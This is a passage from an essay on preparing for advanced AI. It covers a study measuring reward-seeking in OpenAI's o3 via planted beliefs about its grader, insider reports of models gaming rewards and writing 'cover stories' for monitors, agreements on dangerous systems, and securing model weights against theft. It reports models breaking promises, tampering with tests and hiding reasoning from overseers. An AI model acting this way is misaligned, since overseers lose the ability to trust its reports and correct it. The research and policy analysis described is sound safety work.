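As safety work, training on human feedback achieved what its inventors could reasonably have hoped for. It works well where people can judge the answers, but it does not solve the grader problem and may make it worse by training models to win approval.

### Measuring reward-seeking in o3

Until recently, the best evidence that language models try to please their graders came from models that wrote about doing so in their reasoning. This written reasoning is unreliable evidence because a model may act on a belief without mentioning it, or mention a belief that didn't affect its behaviour. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research, developed a direct test for this. They changed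 what a model believed about its grader and observed whether its behaviour changed too.

The researchers had an AI write thousands of documents, such as news articles, company memos and academic papers, that took the false belief for granted, and then trained the model on them. They didn't put the belief in the prompt because a capable model may recognise this as a test. The documents described what the grader rewarded but never showed an AI acting on that knowledge, so the model couldn't just copy an example.

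A model that learns the grader prefers a certain style of code may use that style because it infers that users like it too. The team therefore always made the grader's preference conflict with another one. They trained one copy of a model on documents in which the grader preferred style A and users preferred style B, and another copy on documents with the preferences reversed. If both copies follow the grader, the model gives the grader's preferences more weight than users'. Other versions replaced the users with OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law.

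To check the method, the researchers first trained models to favour a known party. The method identified the right party in most cases, but it rated the model trained to please users as slightly favouring the grader on three of the four sets of tasks.

They then applied it to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved during a training run that aimed only at capability, with no safety training. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader against every other party. Preferences between users, leadership and the law changed comparatively little, so the later versions had not become more responsive to authority in general.

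In one test of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, and then could finish its task only by breaking the promise. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other copy's documents, the grader rewarded honesty while the leadership wanted the task finished.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
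|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The change of belief about doubled the odds of a broken promise in the early version and multiplied them by nearly 70 in the late version. The late version was more honest than the early one when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, so a company that tested only under those conditions would have concluded that further training had improved the model's character. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports, showed a similar pattern.

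Training that rewards cheating made models shift further towards the grader's preference. Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained an open-weight OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, on coding tasks in a way that led it to tamper with the tests. On one style of code, the average shift was 33 percentage points in the original model and 86 in the cheating version. For the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, it was 2 points in the original and 15 in the cheating version.

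The rise in o3 was observed in a single training run, on mostly short tasks. Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their documents many times before the method worked reliably, and more capable models might notice a planted belief. The versions they tested had no safety training, so the figures do not apply to the o3 that customers used. They doubt that such training would remove the tendency, since a model that tries to please its grader can also learn what a safety grader rewards, but they have not shown that this happened in o3. Their results do show that the danger illustrated with a cleaning robot in 2016 can grow during the ordinary training of a commercial model, and that researchers can now measure it.

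### Doubts inside the companies

The second International AI Safety Report, published in February 2026 by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found that reliable testing before release had become harder. Models more often distinguished tests from real use and exploited loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed. The grader problem therefore applies to safety tests too.

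By November, people who build the models had these doubts too. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios article, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. The sources said many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be safely released. Rapid progress in mathematics, science, cybersecurity and AI research had made these models difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

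The sources gave two technical reasons. More capable models are better at gaming their rewards, even if that means bypassing safety measures. They also reveal less of their reasoning, which researchers had relied on to catch bad intentions. In some cases, the sources said, the most advanced models hid their reasoning entirely or wrote a "cover story" to satisfy the people monitoring them.

The sources were anonymous, and "many employees" doesn't specify how many. Alarmed employees are also more likely to talk to a reporter. But the first reason is consistent with what Højmark et al. measured in a much weaker model, and both companies took the concern seriously in their replies. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even at a cost, and that it had already delayed training a recent model to allow for more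 security.

One option under discussion is to keep the most capable models for internal use. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that this "doesn't make it safe", because a company is also responsible for how it trains and uses its own models. Leike's plan has the same problem, since the models best able to take over safety research are the internal ones that these employees do not trust.

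## Agreement on which systems are too dangerous

The argument inside Anthropic and OpenAI over whether to release their strongest models is one that advocates of early preparation had hoped to settle years beforehand. Developers and governments would have to agree on:

- which abilities make a system too dangerous to build, keep or release;
- how to test whether a system has them;
- who may stop a developer whose system fails the test.

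*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) gives the example that states might want the training of a large model to stop if its ability to carry out cyberattacks reaches a certain level on an objective benchmark. Under such a rule, someone has to write the benchmark, choose the level, and find out whether companies in other countries are complying.

Such tests are hard to get right. To test whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon, researchers can give one group of novices the model and another group only the internet, then compare how far each gets with a harmless stand-in task. If the model makes no difference, it may be safe, or the testers may have asked it the wrong questions. The model may also have learned from earlier penalties to hide its bad behaviour. In 2022 Karnofsky called this the King Lear problem, because it is hard to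 know how someone will treat you once they have power over you if you have only seen them without it.

A rule against building a dangerous model, unlike a decision about releasing one, has to apply before there is a model to test. Regulators have therefore used compute, which developers can estimate before training, as a rough proxy for how dangerous a model will be.

### Seven months and twenty-three years

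Biology provides a much faster precedent for agreement than nuclear weapons, the example that people who expected a long process usually had in mind. In 1972 the biochemist Paul Berg and his colleagues at Stanford joined DNA from a cancer-causing monkey virus to DNA from *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The next step was to put the combined DNA into the bacterium. Another scientist, Robert Pollack, warned that this might endanger laboratory workers, and Berg put the work on hold. Within a year, other researchers had made it far easier to combine DNA from any two organisms.

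On 26 July 1974 Berg and several colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to suspend certain experiments until a conference could assess the risks. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, many scientists protested but all of them complied. The conference met at Asilomar in California in February 1975, with about 150 scientists and 16 journalists. The scientists decided, though not unanimously, that the research should go on under strict guidelines, which the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued in July 1976.

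These guidelines dealt with all three matters listed above. They sorted experiments by risk and gave each a level of physical containment, from P1, which was ordinary good practice, to P4, which required airlocks, protective clothing and a shower on the way out. Some experiments also required bacteria so weakened that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. The guidelines banned a few experiments. The NIH paid for most of the research and could withhold money from anyone who disobeyed.

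Katja Grace's report for MIRI, *The Asilomar Conference* (2015), collected explanations for the conference's success from participants and observers. The field was small, had one main funder, and involved few companies yet. The scientists were afraid that outsiders would regulate them unless they regulated themselves, and on the last night a law professor frightened them with a talk on who would be liable if anyone was harmed. The danger also came from experiments that people were about to do, so they did not have to imagine technology fifteen years ahead. *Asilomar and recombinant DNA* (Berg, 2004) gives two other reasons, that the scientists had raised the alarm themselves and that they had finished before an entrenched opposition could form.

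Asilomar suggests that agreement doesn't always take decades. Grace found no sign that anyone had foreseen the technology many years ahead or done early research on its risks, yet the field went from a public warning to enforceable rules in two years. But the agreement was never seriously tested, because the dangers turned out to be almost non-existent. Grace could not tell whether the same scientists would have shut down a large part of their field if the evidence had looked worse. Several of them later remarked that people tended to think their own experiments were safe while agreeing that other people's might not be. The weakened bacteria were also hardier than their designers believed.

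Hurlbut (2025) argues in *Taking responsibility* that the conference's legacy is more the idea that scientists can govern themselves than any particular rule. Berg, however, thought an Asilomar on stem cells or genetically modified crops would fail because of economic self-interest and clashing values. AI has plenty of both, and no single funder could cut off a laboratory that disobeyed. More hopefully, Grace reports that companies were not bound by the guidelines but followed them more rigorously than most universities did.

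Agreement on nuclear weapons came much more slowly. The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature 23 years later, in 1968, and came into force in 1970. According to the United Nations disarmament office's page *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, 191 states have joined, and international inspectors check that members do not divert nuclear material to weapons. An AI treaty that took 23 years from the release of ChatGPT would open for signature in 2045.

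The delay came despite an early start. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, describe how the physicist Niels Bohr warned Churchill and Roosevelt of an arms race in 1944, before there was a bomb. In June 1946 the American government proposed international control of atomic energy, and the Soviet Union responded with its own plan a few days later. The talks had failed by the end of the year. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that radical schemes can win broad support when a danger is obvious, but that much of this support may be fleeting or cynical. They think mistrust and conflicting interests were more than enough to make the talks fail.

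The 23 years are therefore a poor estimate of how much work a treaty takes. For much of that time, diplomats were waiting for the two powers to want one, and more preparation in 1944 would hardly have made Stalin and Truman trust each other. But people did have to learn how to inspect. Baker found that all the strongest nuclear inspection systems grew out of weaker ones. Inspectors at first checked only research reactors, and later all of a country's nuclear facilities. For decades they concentrated on sites that governments had declared, and they repeatedly missed secret ones. Governments strengthened the system after Iraq came close to building a bomb despite inspections, and the strongest version has had no known major failure.

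For AI, Baker recommends developing a secure and affordable way to inspect the chips in data centres without exposing their owners' secrets. He also recommends setting up a limited first inspection system, with legal powers that governments could quickly extend "if and when the political will arises". This is a better argument for starting early than the number of years alone, since it doesn't assume that anyone can speed up the politics.

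Zaidi and Dafoe list several reasons why AI may be harder to control than the bomb was. Private companies lead its development, it already has great economic value, and its risks are subtler. A country that can retaliate after any nuclear attack gains little from building more bombs, while more capable AI may always be worth having. People in 1946 also knew what the bomb had done to Hiroshima, whereas AI may cause no comparable disaster before people have to decide on the rules.

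### Principles, a charter and a withheld model

The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) sets out 23 principles that came out of a meeting of AI researchers at Asilomar in January 2017. More than 5,700 people have signed them. Most are broad aims, such as sharing the benefits of AI widely. One is that developers should cooperate so that nobody cuts corners on safety. The closest they come to describing a dangerous system is the principle that AI should be subject to "strict safety and control measures" if it improves or copies itself in a way that could rapidly increase its quality or quantity. The signatories did not decide what would count as strict or who would check. Companies that now use AI to do much of their AI research are getting close to what this principle describes.

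The next year OpenAI made a more definite promise in its charter. If another project that shared its values and cared about safety came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". The offer was unusual for a laboratory and directly addressed the fear of a last-minute race. But the trigger depended on a forecast, and OpenAI would judge whether the rival deserved help. By the forecasts that Lifland and his colleagues made in November 2026, some company may already meet the timing condition. OpenAI published new principles in April 2026 that leave out the promise to step aside, according to a news report carried by index.vn, although the old charter was still on its website in June.

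OpenAI also made the first well-known attempt to withhold a language model as too dangerous to release. In February 2019, *Better language models and their implications* introduced GPT-2, which could write coherent paragraphs on many subjects. Concerned about malicious uses, OpenAI held back the full model and released a much smaller one with 124 million weights. It then released larger versions in stages, with time between them to look for harm. In August, after releasing a version with 774 million weights, OpenAI planned to release the full model within months unless partners' findings or actual misuse changed its mind. It released the full model, with 1.5 billion weights, in November. OpenAI acknowledged that others had by then released larger models, and said it had kept to its staged plan to give the field a complete test case.

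Most academics who worked on language were unimpressed when OpenAI withheld GPT-2. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, lists their complaints, including that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI had no reason to withhold it except to attract attention. They were largely right about the model. OpenAI found no strong evidence of misuse, and GPT-2 looks harmless compared with systems that anyone can now download. The decision was easier to defend as practice for withholding more dangerous models. A developer can release a model later but can't take it back once others have copied it, so a developer who is unsure loses less by waiting. But the false alarm damaged credibility, because it gave people who heard it a reason to ignore the next one. OpenAI also had no agreed test for danger and had to rely on its own judgement.

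Later that year, Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds work on AI risk, suggested a different way to prepare. In Palladium's *‘We Might Need to Regulate Concentrated Computing Power’*, he argued that algorithms are very hard to regulate but large concentrations of chips are hard to hide, because satellites can detect signs of the energy they use. He was unsure whether governments should regulate compute, but "pretty sure" that they should prepare to be able to, as they do with nuclear materials.

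### Karnofsky's minefield

In December 2022 Karnofsky put these ideas in order. ChatGPT was a few weeks old, but he was condensing a longer analysis that he had published in September. He compared the development of powerful AI to a race through a minefield. Each player hopes to get ahead of the others, but anyone who moves too quickly may set off a mine, and a single mine is big enough to endanger them all. He thought ordinary commercial incentives would not make the players careful enough, and described how restraint might spread:

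1. Researchers develop a reasonable set of tests for whether an AI system might be dangerous.
2. The leading companies promise not to build or deploy a system that is dangerous according to the tests.
3. Newer companies feel pressure to make the same promise, because refusing would put off employees and investors.
4. Governments write similar principles into regulation and enforceable treaties.
5. Governments look for dangerous projects, including ones abroad, and stop them by means that range from threats of sanctions to military attack.

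The longer analysis described an organisation that would track the most advanced projects and censure or shut down dangerous ones. Karnofsky (2022) left open whether it would be a private non-profit or an international agency backed by a treaty. If other developers seemed likely to deploy unsafe systems whose harm nobody could contain, the organisation was to recommend drastic action, such as clamping down on AI development generally.

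Karnofsky also wanted companies to practice assessing threats and avoiding races before they needed to, and he expected their first attempts to be clumsy. On this view, early steps can be useful even if they are weak, as inspections of research reactors were.

The plan depended heavily on promises. Karnofsky thought people inside a company would find it hard to go back on a public commitment. His example was Google's 2018 pledge not to design or deploy AI for weapons, which Google removed in February 2025.

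The usual objection to any such promise is that restraint lets someone less careful take the lead. Suppose a company thinks its own system has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe and its rival's has a 20% chance. If the company stops and the rival carries on, the world faces the larger risk, so carrying on looks like the responsible choice. But the rival may put the risk at 5% for its own system and 20% for the company's. Even the biologists of the 1970s, who had far less money at stake, tended to trust their own experiments over other people's.

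A treaty would avoid this by having everyone stop together, but someone has to enforce it. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) points out that no third party enforces arms control, so states have to punish violations themselves, and they may cheat if they expect an advantage from it. Agreements are also harder to maintain when more people can obtain the technology. Baker replies that good inspection reduces the temptation to cheat, because a state that expects to be caught quickly has less to gain and less reason to fear that others are cheating. This is persuasive where dangerous training needs a large, visible data centre, but will be less so if the same training becomes possible on a few ordinary machines.

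Karnofsky has since questioned whether developers want to stop at all. By July 2025 he was working at Anthropic, and in an interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin he rejected the common view that everyone wishes they could slow down but feels forced to race. If he is right, inspection solves only part of the problem. Verifying that others have stopped won't persuade a company that doesn't want to stop, so the law or public pressure would have to give it a reason.

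Etzioni's complaint that worrying about distant AI distracts from present harms came up again once governments took an interest. In 2023, more than 100 organisations, including trade unions, signed a letter calling Britain's AI safety summit a missed opportunity because it gave so little space to people already affected by AI. This was a fair criticism of the guest list. Present harms and future risks compete less for attention in lawmaking. The European Union addressed both in one act, which bans practices such as social scoring and places duties on the developers of the most powerful models. An agency that has learned to inspect AI used in hiring will already have staff and legal powers that a regulator of advanced AI would otherwise have to build from nothing.

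### What people agreed to from 2023 to 2025

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published a letter asking all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It was the first large public demand of this kind after ChatGPT's release, and it skipped most of Karnofsky's steps. Nearly 32,000 people signed the letter, but the laboratories did not pause their training.

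Governments took a more modest first step at Bletchley Park in November 2023. There, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union declared that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and named cybersecurity and biotechnology as particular concerns. They promised to work on a shared understanding of the risks but set no limits. Britain and the United States also founded institutes to test advanced models, so government bodies took on the first of Karnofsky's steps.

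Meanwhile, companies wrote their own rules. Anthropic published a "responsible scaling policy" in September 2023, OpenAI followed in December with a "preparedness framework", and Google DeepMind published its version in May 2024. Anthropic loosely modelled its safety levels on the biosafety levels that laboratories use, which closely resemble the P1 to P4 containment levels of 1976. For each level, the company described abilities that would require stronger safeguards, and it promised to pause training if its safeguards fell behind. In May 2025 it applied its third level for the first time, releasing Claude Opus 4 with extra protections because it could no longer rule out that the model would give real help to people trying to make biological or chemical weapons.

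At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies from several countries, including Zhipu from China, made a promise close to the one Karnofsky had described. They agreed to publish the thresholds at which they would consider a risk intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep the risk below those thresholds. But each company would choose its own thresholds and decide whether it had crossed them. By the end of 2025, about a dozen companies had published such a policy, but some of the Seoul signatories had not. Investment got much more attention at the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and the United States and Britain declined to sign its closing statement.

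The European Union's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, is the most important binding rule. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Since August 2025, the developer of such a model has had to test it, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover and require it to withdraw a model from the market.

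The compute threshold is easy to apply, but it is a poor measure of danger. By mid-2025 Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above it, most of which nobody considered a threat to humanity. Better algorithms also let developers reach the same abilities with less compute. If the requirement halves every two and a half years, the middle of the range that Cotra used in 2020, a model that needs 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP today will need only half the threshold in five years, and the presumption will no longer apply to it. The Commission can update the threshold and designate models below it. The threshold works best for choosing which models to examine. The Act also mainly concerns models that developers put on the European market, so it may not cover one that a company uses only for its own research.

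American rules have been less stable. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. In 2024, California's governor vetoed a bill that would have barred developers from releasing models with an unreasonable risk of causing mass casualties or similar harm. A year later he signed a milder law that requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents, but lets them decide what is too dangerous.

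In autumn 2025 more than 200 prominent people called on governments to agree by the end of 2026 on "red lines" that AI must never cross, and suggested bans on uses such as giving AI control of nuclear weapons. The Future of Life Institute published a separate statement that autumn calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. It has more than 106,000 signatures. Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, had already accepted one such line in November 2024, when they affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. That limits how states use AI but does little to restrict which systems anyone may build. With less than a month of 2026 left, governments had not reached the wider agreement.

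| Step | Definition of a dangerous system | Binding force | What it has stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asilomar AI principles, 2017 | In outline only: AI that rapidly improves or copies itself | None | Nothing known |
| OpenAI's charter, 2018 | None; the trigger is a rival close to AGI | The company's own promise | Nothing known |
| Staged release of GPT-2, 2019 | None; OpenAI used its judgement | None | Delayed the full model by nine months |
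| Pause letter, 2023 | Anything more powerful than GPT-4 | None | Nothing |
| Bletchley declaration, 2023 | Areas of concern, without thresholds | None | Nothing |
| Company frameworks, from 2023 | Yes, but each company has its own | Mostly voluntary | Changed the safeguards for some releases |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Left to each company | None | No known case |
| European AI Act, in force 2024 | A compute threshold that triggers duties | Law | No known case |
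| Calls for red lines and a ban on superintelligence, 2025 | Broad categories, without agreed tests | None | Nothing |

The definitions became more precise over these years, mainly in the company frameworks. The only clear delay in the table was for a model that turned out to be harmless. But a threshold can be useful without stopping a release, as when Anthropic added protections to Claude Opus 4, so not every release is a failure of the rules.

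### The pauses of 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause even if other developers did not. It argued that if one developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful companies might set the pace. This is the old objection about rivals, and Anthropic had done more than any other company to establish the promise. Karnofsky's plan relied on the leading companies to bind themselves first, so that governments would have a working standard to copy. Anthropic can fairly say that a pause by one company is worth less than a pause by all, but a promise that lapses when competition becomes intense gives governments little to copy.

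OpenAI had put less emphasis on unilateral pauses, but it carried out two in the same year. In August it announced a two-week stop to some reinforcement learning. After a research model later gained limited access to the internet, the company paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. The second pause is the clearest case so far of a frontier developer halting work because of danger. However, it was a response to an accident, no outside body ordered it or decided when it should end, and it did not bind any other developer. Eleven days is also too short to tell whether a company that shows restraint loses its lead.

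The changes that followed are more substantial than the pause. OpenAI reported in November that its frontier training now runs without live internet access, and that a central system can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI also requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. It therefore now has a procedure for deciding who may stop a model at each stage, including internal use, though outsiders still have to trust the company to use that procedure.

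The American government has not offered to take over that decision. In early November President Trump told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. Two weeks later, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but his government opposed "any form of robust regulation". Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, which makes a stronger federal law more likely, but such a law would normally need Trump's signature.

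China's government is more willing to regulate. Its economic planning agency said on 3 November that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system. The same month *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. In 2025 China had proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation. An essay does not commit the government to anything, and domestic standards do not limit what foreign companies build, but the standards could supply some of the tests that an international agreement would need.

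American and Chinese officials now talk about dangers that people worried about AI struggled to get anyone to discuss in 2015. Neither government has publicly offered to let the other inspect its data centres, and the American condition about China leaves little room for restraint until someone can check what China is doing.

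## Protecting frontier models from theft

An agreement on dangerous models binds only the developers who accept it, so a thief who copies a model can run it without the tests and safeguards that its developer agreed to. Advocates of early preparation therefore wanted AI companies to secure their models before the models became valuable or dangerous enough to steal.

### A costly training run and a cheap copy

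The weights are what a thief would want most. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, explains that they contain the result of the huge amount of compute, vast collection of text and many algorithmic improvements needed to train a leading model. The report cites estimates that training cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words), so for the price of training GPT-4, a thief with the weights could have generated some 12 trillion words. The thief would also need to know how the parts of the network fit together, but might be able to work that out from the weights.

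A developer can't enforce its safeguards on a stolen model. Jeffrey Ladish runs Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies how people could misuse AI. In *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Ladish (2024) describes how his group removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 for a few hundred dollars. He also expects anyone willing to steal a model to be less careful with it than its developer. Leike's plan to hand alignment research over to AI, for example, depends on the developer patiently checking the results, and someone under enough pressure to steal a model is unlikely to do that.

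Weights are also easier to guard than a company's other secrets. Many engineers need to know a network's design, and they can remember it. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, too much for anyone to memorise, and most people who work with the model only need to send it questions and read the answers.

### Two harms and a failed search

In 2019 Zabel and Muehlhauser, who worked at Open Philanthropy, described two ways theft could lead to disaster. A malicious or careless group might steal the leading technology and become the first to use transformative AI. Theft could also make a race between developers less stable and make them all hurry. Suppose a company believes it is a year ahead and wants to spend six months testing a new model. If a rival could steal the model at any moment, the company can't rely on its lead and has less reason to wait.

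Open Philanthropy's search for a security expert gave some evidence of how long it takes to build up security. In February 2018 it began looking for one full-time expert to help the organisations it funded, and by mid-2019 it had not found anyone suitable. Senior security professionals told it they could choose among many attractive jobs, some with salaries in the millions of dollars. A job at a charitable funder carried less prestige in their field. Open Philanthropy also knew too little about security to judge candidates well, and it was wary of giving a stranger access to its grantees' weak points.

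Zabel and Muehlhauser estimated that organisations working on catastrophic risks could use about 3 to 15 such experts at the time, mostly for AI. They thought demand would more likely than not exceed 25 within ten years, and that it was at least plausible it would exceed 75. They advised people with a technical background to train in a top industry team, such as Google's. One reader replied that the post had led them to apply for a six-month rotation there as a security engineer.

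One funder's failure to fill one unusual post is weak evidence of how fast an AI company could hire. In 2022 Anthropic's security team consisted of Ladish and a colleague, both part-time. By February 2024, when Ladish gave his talk, he had left and the team had grown to a few dozen people under a former Google security specialist. The company planned to double it soon. So Anthropic alone had probably passed the figure of 25 in half the time that Zabel and Muehlhauser allowed for the whole field. They were counting people with a particular focus on catastrophe, though, which some of Anthropic's staff may have lacked. Comparable figures for the other leading companies are hard to find.

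Money clearly shortened the wait but did not end the shortage of security staff. 80,000 Hours' *Why we’re adding information security to our list of priority career paths* reported that in 2023 AI labs were still saying security roles were very important and difficult to fill. Experience in ordinary companies doesn't always carry over, either. In a discussion under a career review by Bloomfield, a commenter described how a security chief at a large technology company, when asked how AI start-ups should protect themselves, suggested buying insurance against break-ins. Insurance would cover the start-up's losses but would not help anyone harmed by the stolen model. The commenter added that many security professionals explicitly do not try to keep out governments.

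### The case for an extraordinary effort

While Ladish was still at Anthropic, he and Lennart Heim, an AI governance researcher, set out a longer argument. They thought a safe path to AGI would need far better security than companies normally have, and that the work should begin at once.

Frontier models were hard to protect partly because an attacker could get in at so many places. The paper that introduced GPT-3 had 31 authors, each with a computer and some access to the model, and people are usually easier to fool than machines. The model also depended on cloud computers and on separate systems for collecting data, training, testing and serving customers. All of these run mostly on software from outside the company. The core of the Linux operating system alone has more than 20 million lines of code, and a flaw in any component might be enough to let an attacker in.

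Ladish and Heim also expected the attackers to include the most capable governments. An AI company holds valuable commercial secrets, its models may have military uses, and officials can read the same arguments about AGI as everyone else. A government that believes AGI will decide the balance of power has a motive to steal it, whether or not those arguments are right.

Those arguing for stronger security could cite many past failures. Spies got into the Manhattan Project despite its strong reasons for secrecy. Between 2011 and 2013, Chinese hackers targeted more than 100 American drone companies and stole designs. In his talk, Ladish added the F-35 fighter, whose plans China obtained partly through less secure contractors, and the theft of 22 million personnel records from the American government. Non-state groups are also a danger. In 2022, one that seems to have consisted largely of teenagers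 broke into Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, and took source code and the login details of 71,000 employees.

A list of break-ins cannot show how often good security works, because nobody hears about the attacks that fail. Ladish said that ordinary computers had become much harder to hack since 2000. But the list also leaves out most of the successful attacks. He compared leaked lists of the US National Security Agency's (NSA) targets with the attacks that had become public, and found that most of the targets never appeared in the news. The examples still show that neither money nor a strong motive is enough to keep a determined government out.

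Security is hard to add later, which is the part of the argument most relevant to timing. Ladish and Heim recommended starting with cheap measures, such as up-to-date devices, encryption and strong login checks, followed by costly ones such as background checks. A company with 50 employees can decide fairly easily who may access the model weights. Once it has thousands of employees, several data centres and habits built around open access, restricting that access means rebuilding systems that people use every day.

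### Three objections

Some readers doubted that any company could keep out a leading state. One of them thought AI labs could defend themselves against most attackers, but saw no way to stop the best-resourced governments from recruiting an insider or compromising a supplier to get at least the source code. This reader suspected that treaties or mutual threats would also be needed. One of the authors agreed that an ordinary technology company could not keep such governments out, and called it an open question whether an extraordinary effort could. The question was worth answering because many plans for making AI safe would fail if AGI projects were impossible to secure.

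That is a reason to investigate early, which costs much less than building everything early. It also connects this preparation to the previous one, because a country that can't protect its models has a greater need for an agreement with the countries that might steal them.

Another reader asked what there was to steal, since companies published most of their methods and outsiders had soon built their own versions of GPT-3 and of OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2. The reply was that publishing habits had been changing since OpenAI withheld GPT-2, and that companies would publish less as the ways to misuse their systems became more obvious. Karnofsky urged companies that year to share information selectively. The forecast soon proved right when OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 without disclosing its size, training data or how it was built.

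Another objection was that spying can calm a race. A government that learns its rivals are still far from transformative AI has less reason to cut corners, and spies can help check whether others are keeping a treaty. The reader who raised this still expected better security to do more good than harm. Inspections like the ones Baker proposed would offer similar reassurance, and Zabel and Muehlhauser had hoped that new cryptographic methods would let developers prove how they were using their compute. Until such checks are ready, the objection gives some reason not to keep a project's progress secret, but little reason not to guard the weights, because a spy can find out how far a project has got without taking the model.

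### RAND's five levels

By 2024, AI companies had begun to promise safeguards in proportion to the danger of their models, so "better security" was no longer exact enough. RAND interviewed 32 experts, including government specialists and senior staff at AI companies, and used their judgements to set out five security levels. Each level is defined by the attackers it should be able to stop, and includes everything the lower levels require.

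| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Regular software updates, strong login checks, basic staff training |
| 2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, guarded data centres, reviews by outsiders |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Strict limits on access to the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, two independent layers of security |
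| 4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Protections built into hardware, four independent layers |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network except when serving users, eight independent layers |

Levels 4 and 5 differ mostly in how high a priority the theft is for the attacker. Each year, the most capable countries can carry out more than a hundred operations of the kind that level 4 should stop, but only a handful of the kind that calls for level 5. A company therefore needs level 5 only if a leading government wants its model more than almost anything else. Ladish thinks that is a realistic expectation for the top AI companies.

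Extra layers help because an attacker has to defeat all of them. If each layer had a one-in-ten chance of failing, and the failures were unrelated, two layers would fail together once in a hundred times and eight once in a hundred million. Real layers are never that independent, since several may depend on the same employee, supplier or piece of software. RAND also warns that heavy spending against one sort of attack doesn't make up for a gap elsewhere.

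Some of the stricter measures take advantage of the weights' size by using hardware to limit how fast data can leave the system that holds them. If the weights take up 2 terabytes and the connection carries 100 kilobytes a second, the model can still send out more than 16,000 words a second, but copying the weights would take about 230 days, long enough for someone to notice. Some of RAND's experts thought such limits extremely useful and almost harmless to customers, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful. Both groups may be right about different cases, since a research model with a few hundred users needs far less capacity than a chatbot with hundreds of millions.

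The experts largely agreed on levels 1 and 2 but disagreed more about the higher levels. A few thought that the measures for level 3 would stop any attacker. Others claimed that no system could seriously hinder a leading state's top-priority operation. Some also insisted that weights can't be secure unless a company reduces the number of staff who can access them to a few dozen at most, while others considered this unnecessary or impractical.

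### One year or five

RAND listed urgent steps that the leading companies had not yet fully taken, such as keeping all copies of the model weights on a few monitored systems and hiring skilled outsiders to test the defences. It estimated that most of these steps were feasible within about a year if a company made them a priority.

RAND judged defence against the most capable states, its level 5, impossible at the time for models connected to the internet, and thought that the necessary measures might take, "e.g., five years" to develop and install. Companies would need new hardware that lets a model answer questions without exposing its weights, and perhaps differently built data centres. They would probably also need help from the national security agencies. RAND left out any measure that required new science, and Ladish considers the problem more tractable than alignment because solving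 it requires none.

RAND gives the five-year figure as an example and shows no calculation behind it. Ladish said he hoped someone would prove it wrong. If the work does take five years, it would finish in 2029 if begun when RAND published its report in 2024, in 2027 if begun when Ladish and Heim wrote in 2022, and in 2024 if begun when Zabel and Muehlhauser wrote in 2019. RAND also advised companies that have to climb several levels in a few years to start on the slowest measures of the higher levels while they are still completing the lower ones.

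It is less certain that starting in 2019 would have saved five years. Nobody then knew that the models worth stealing would be terabyte-sized language models that answer questions for hundreds of millions of people over the internet. Engineers might have designed hardware for something else, as Ord's warning about nearsightedness suggests. But isolated networks, vetted staff and trustworthy suppliers help protect almost any secret, so this problem affects security less than it affects alignment research.

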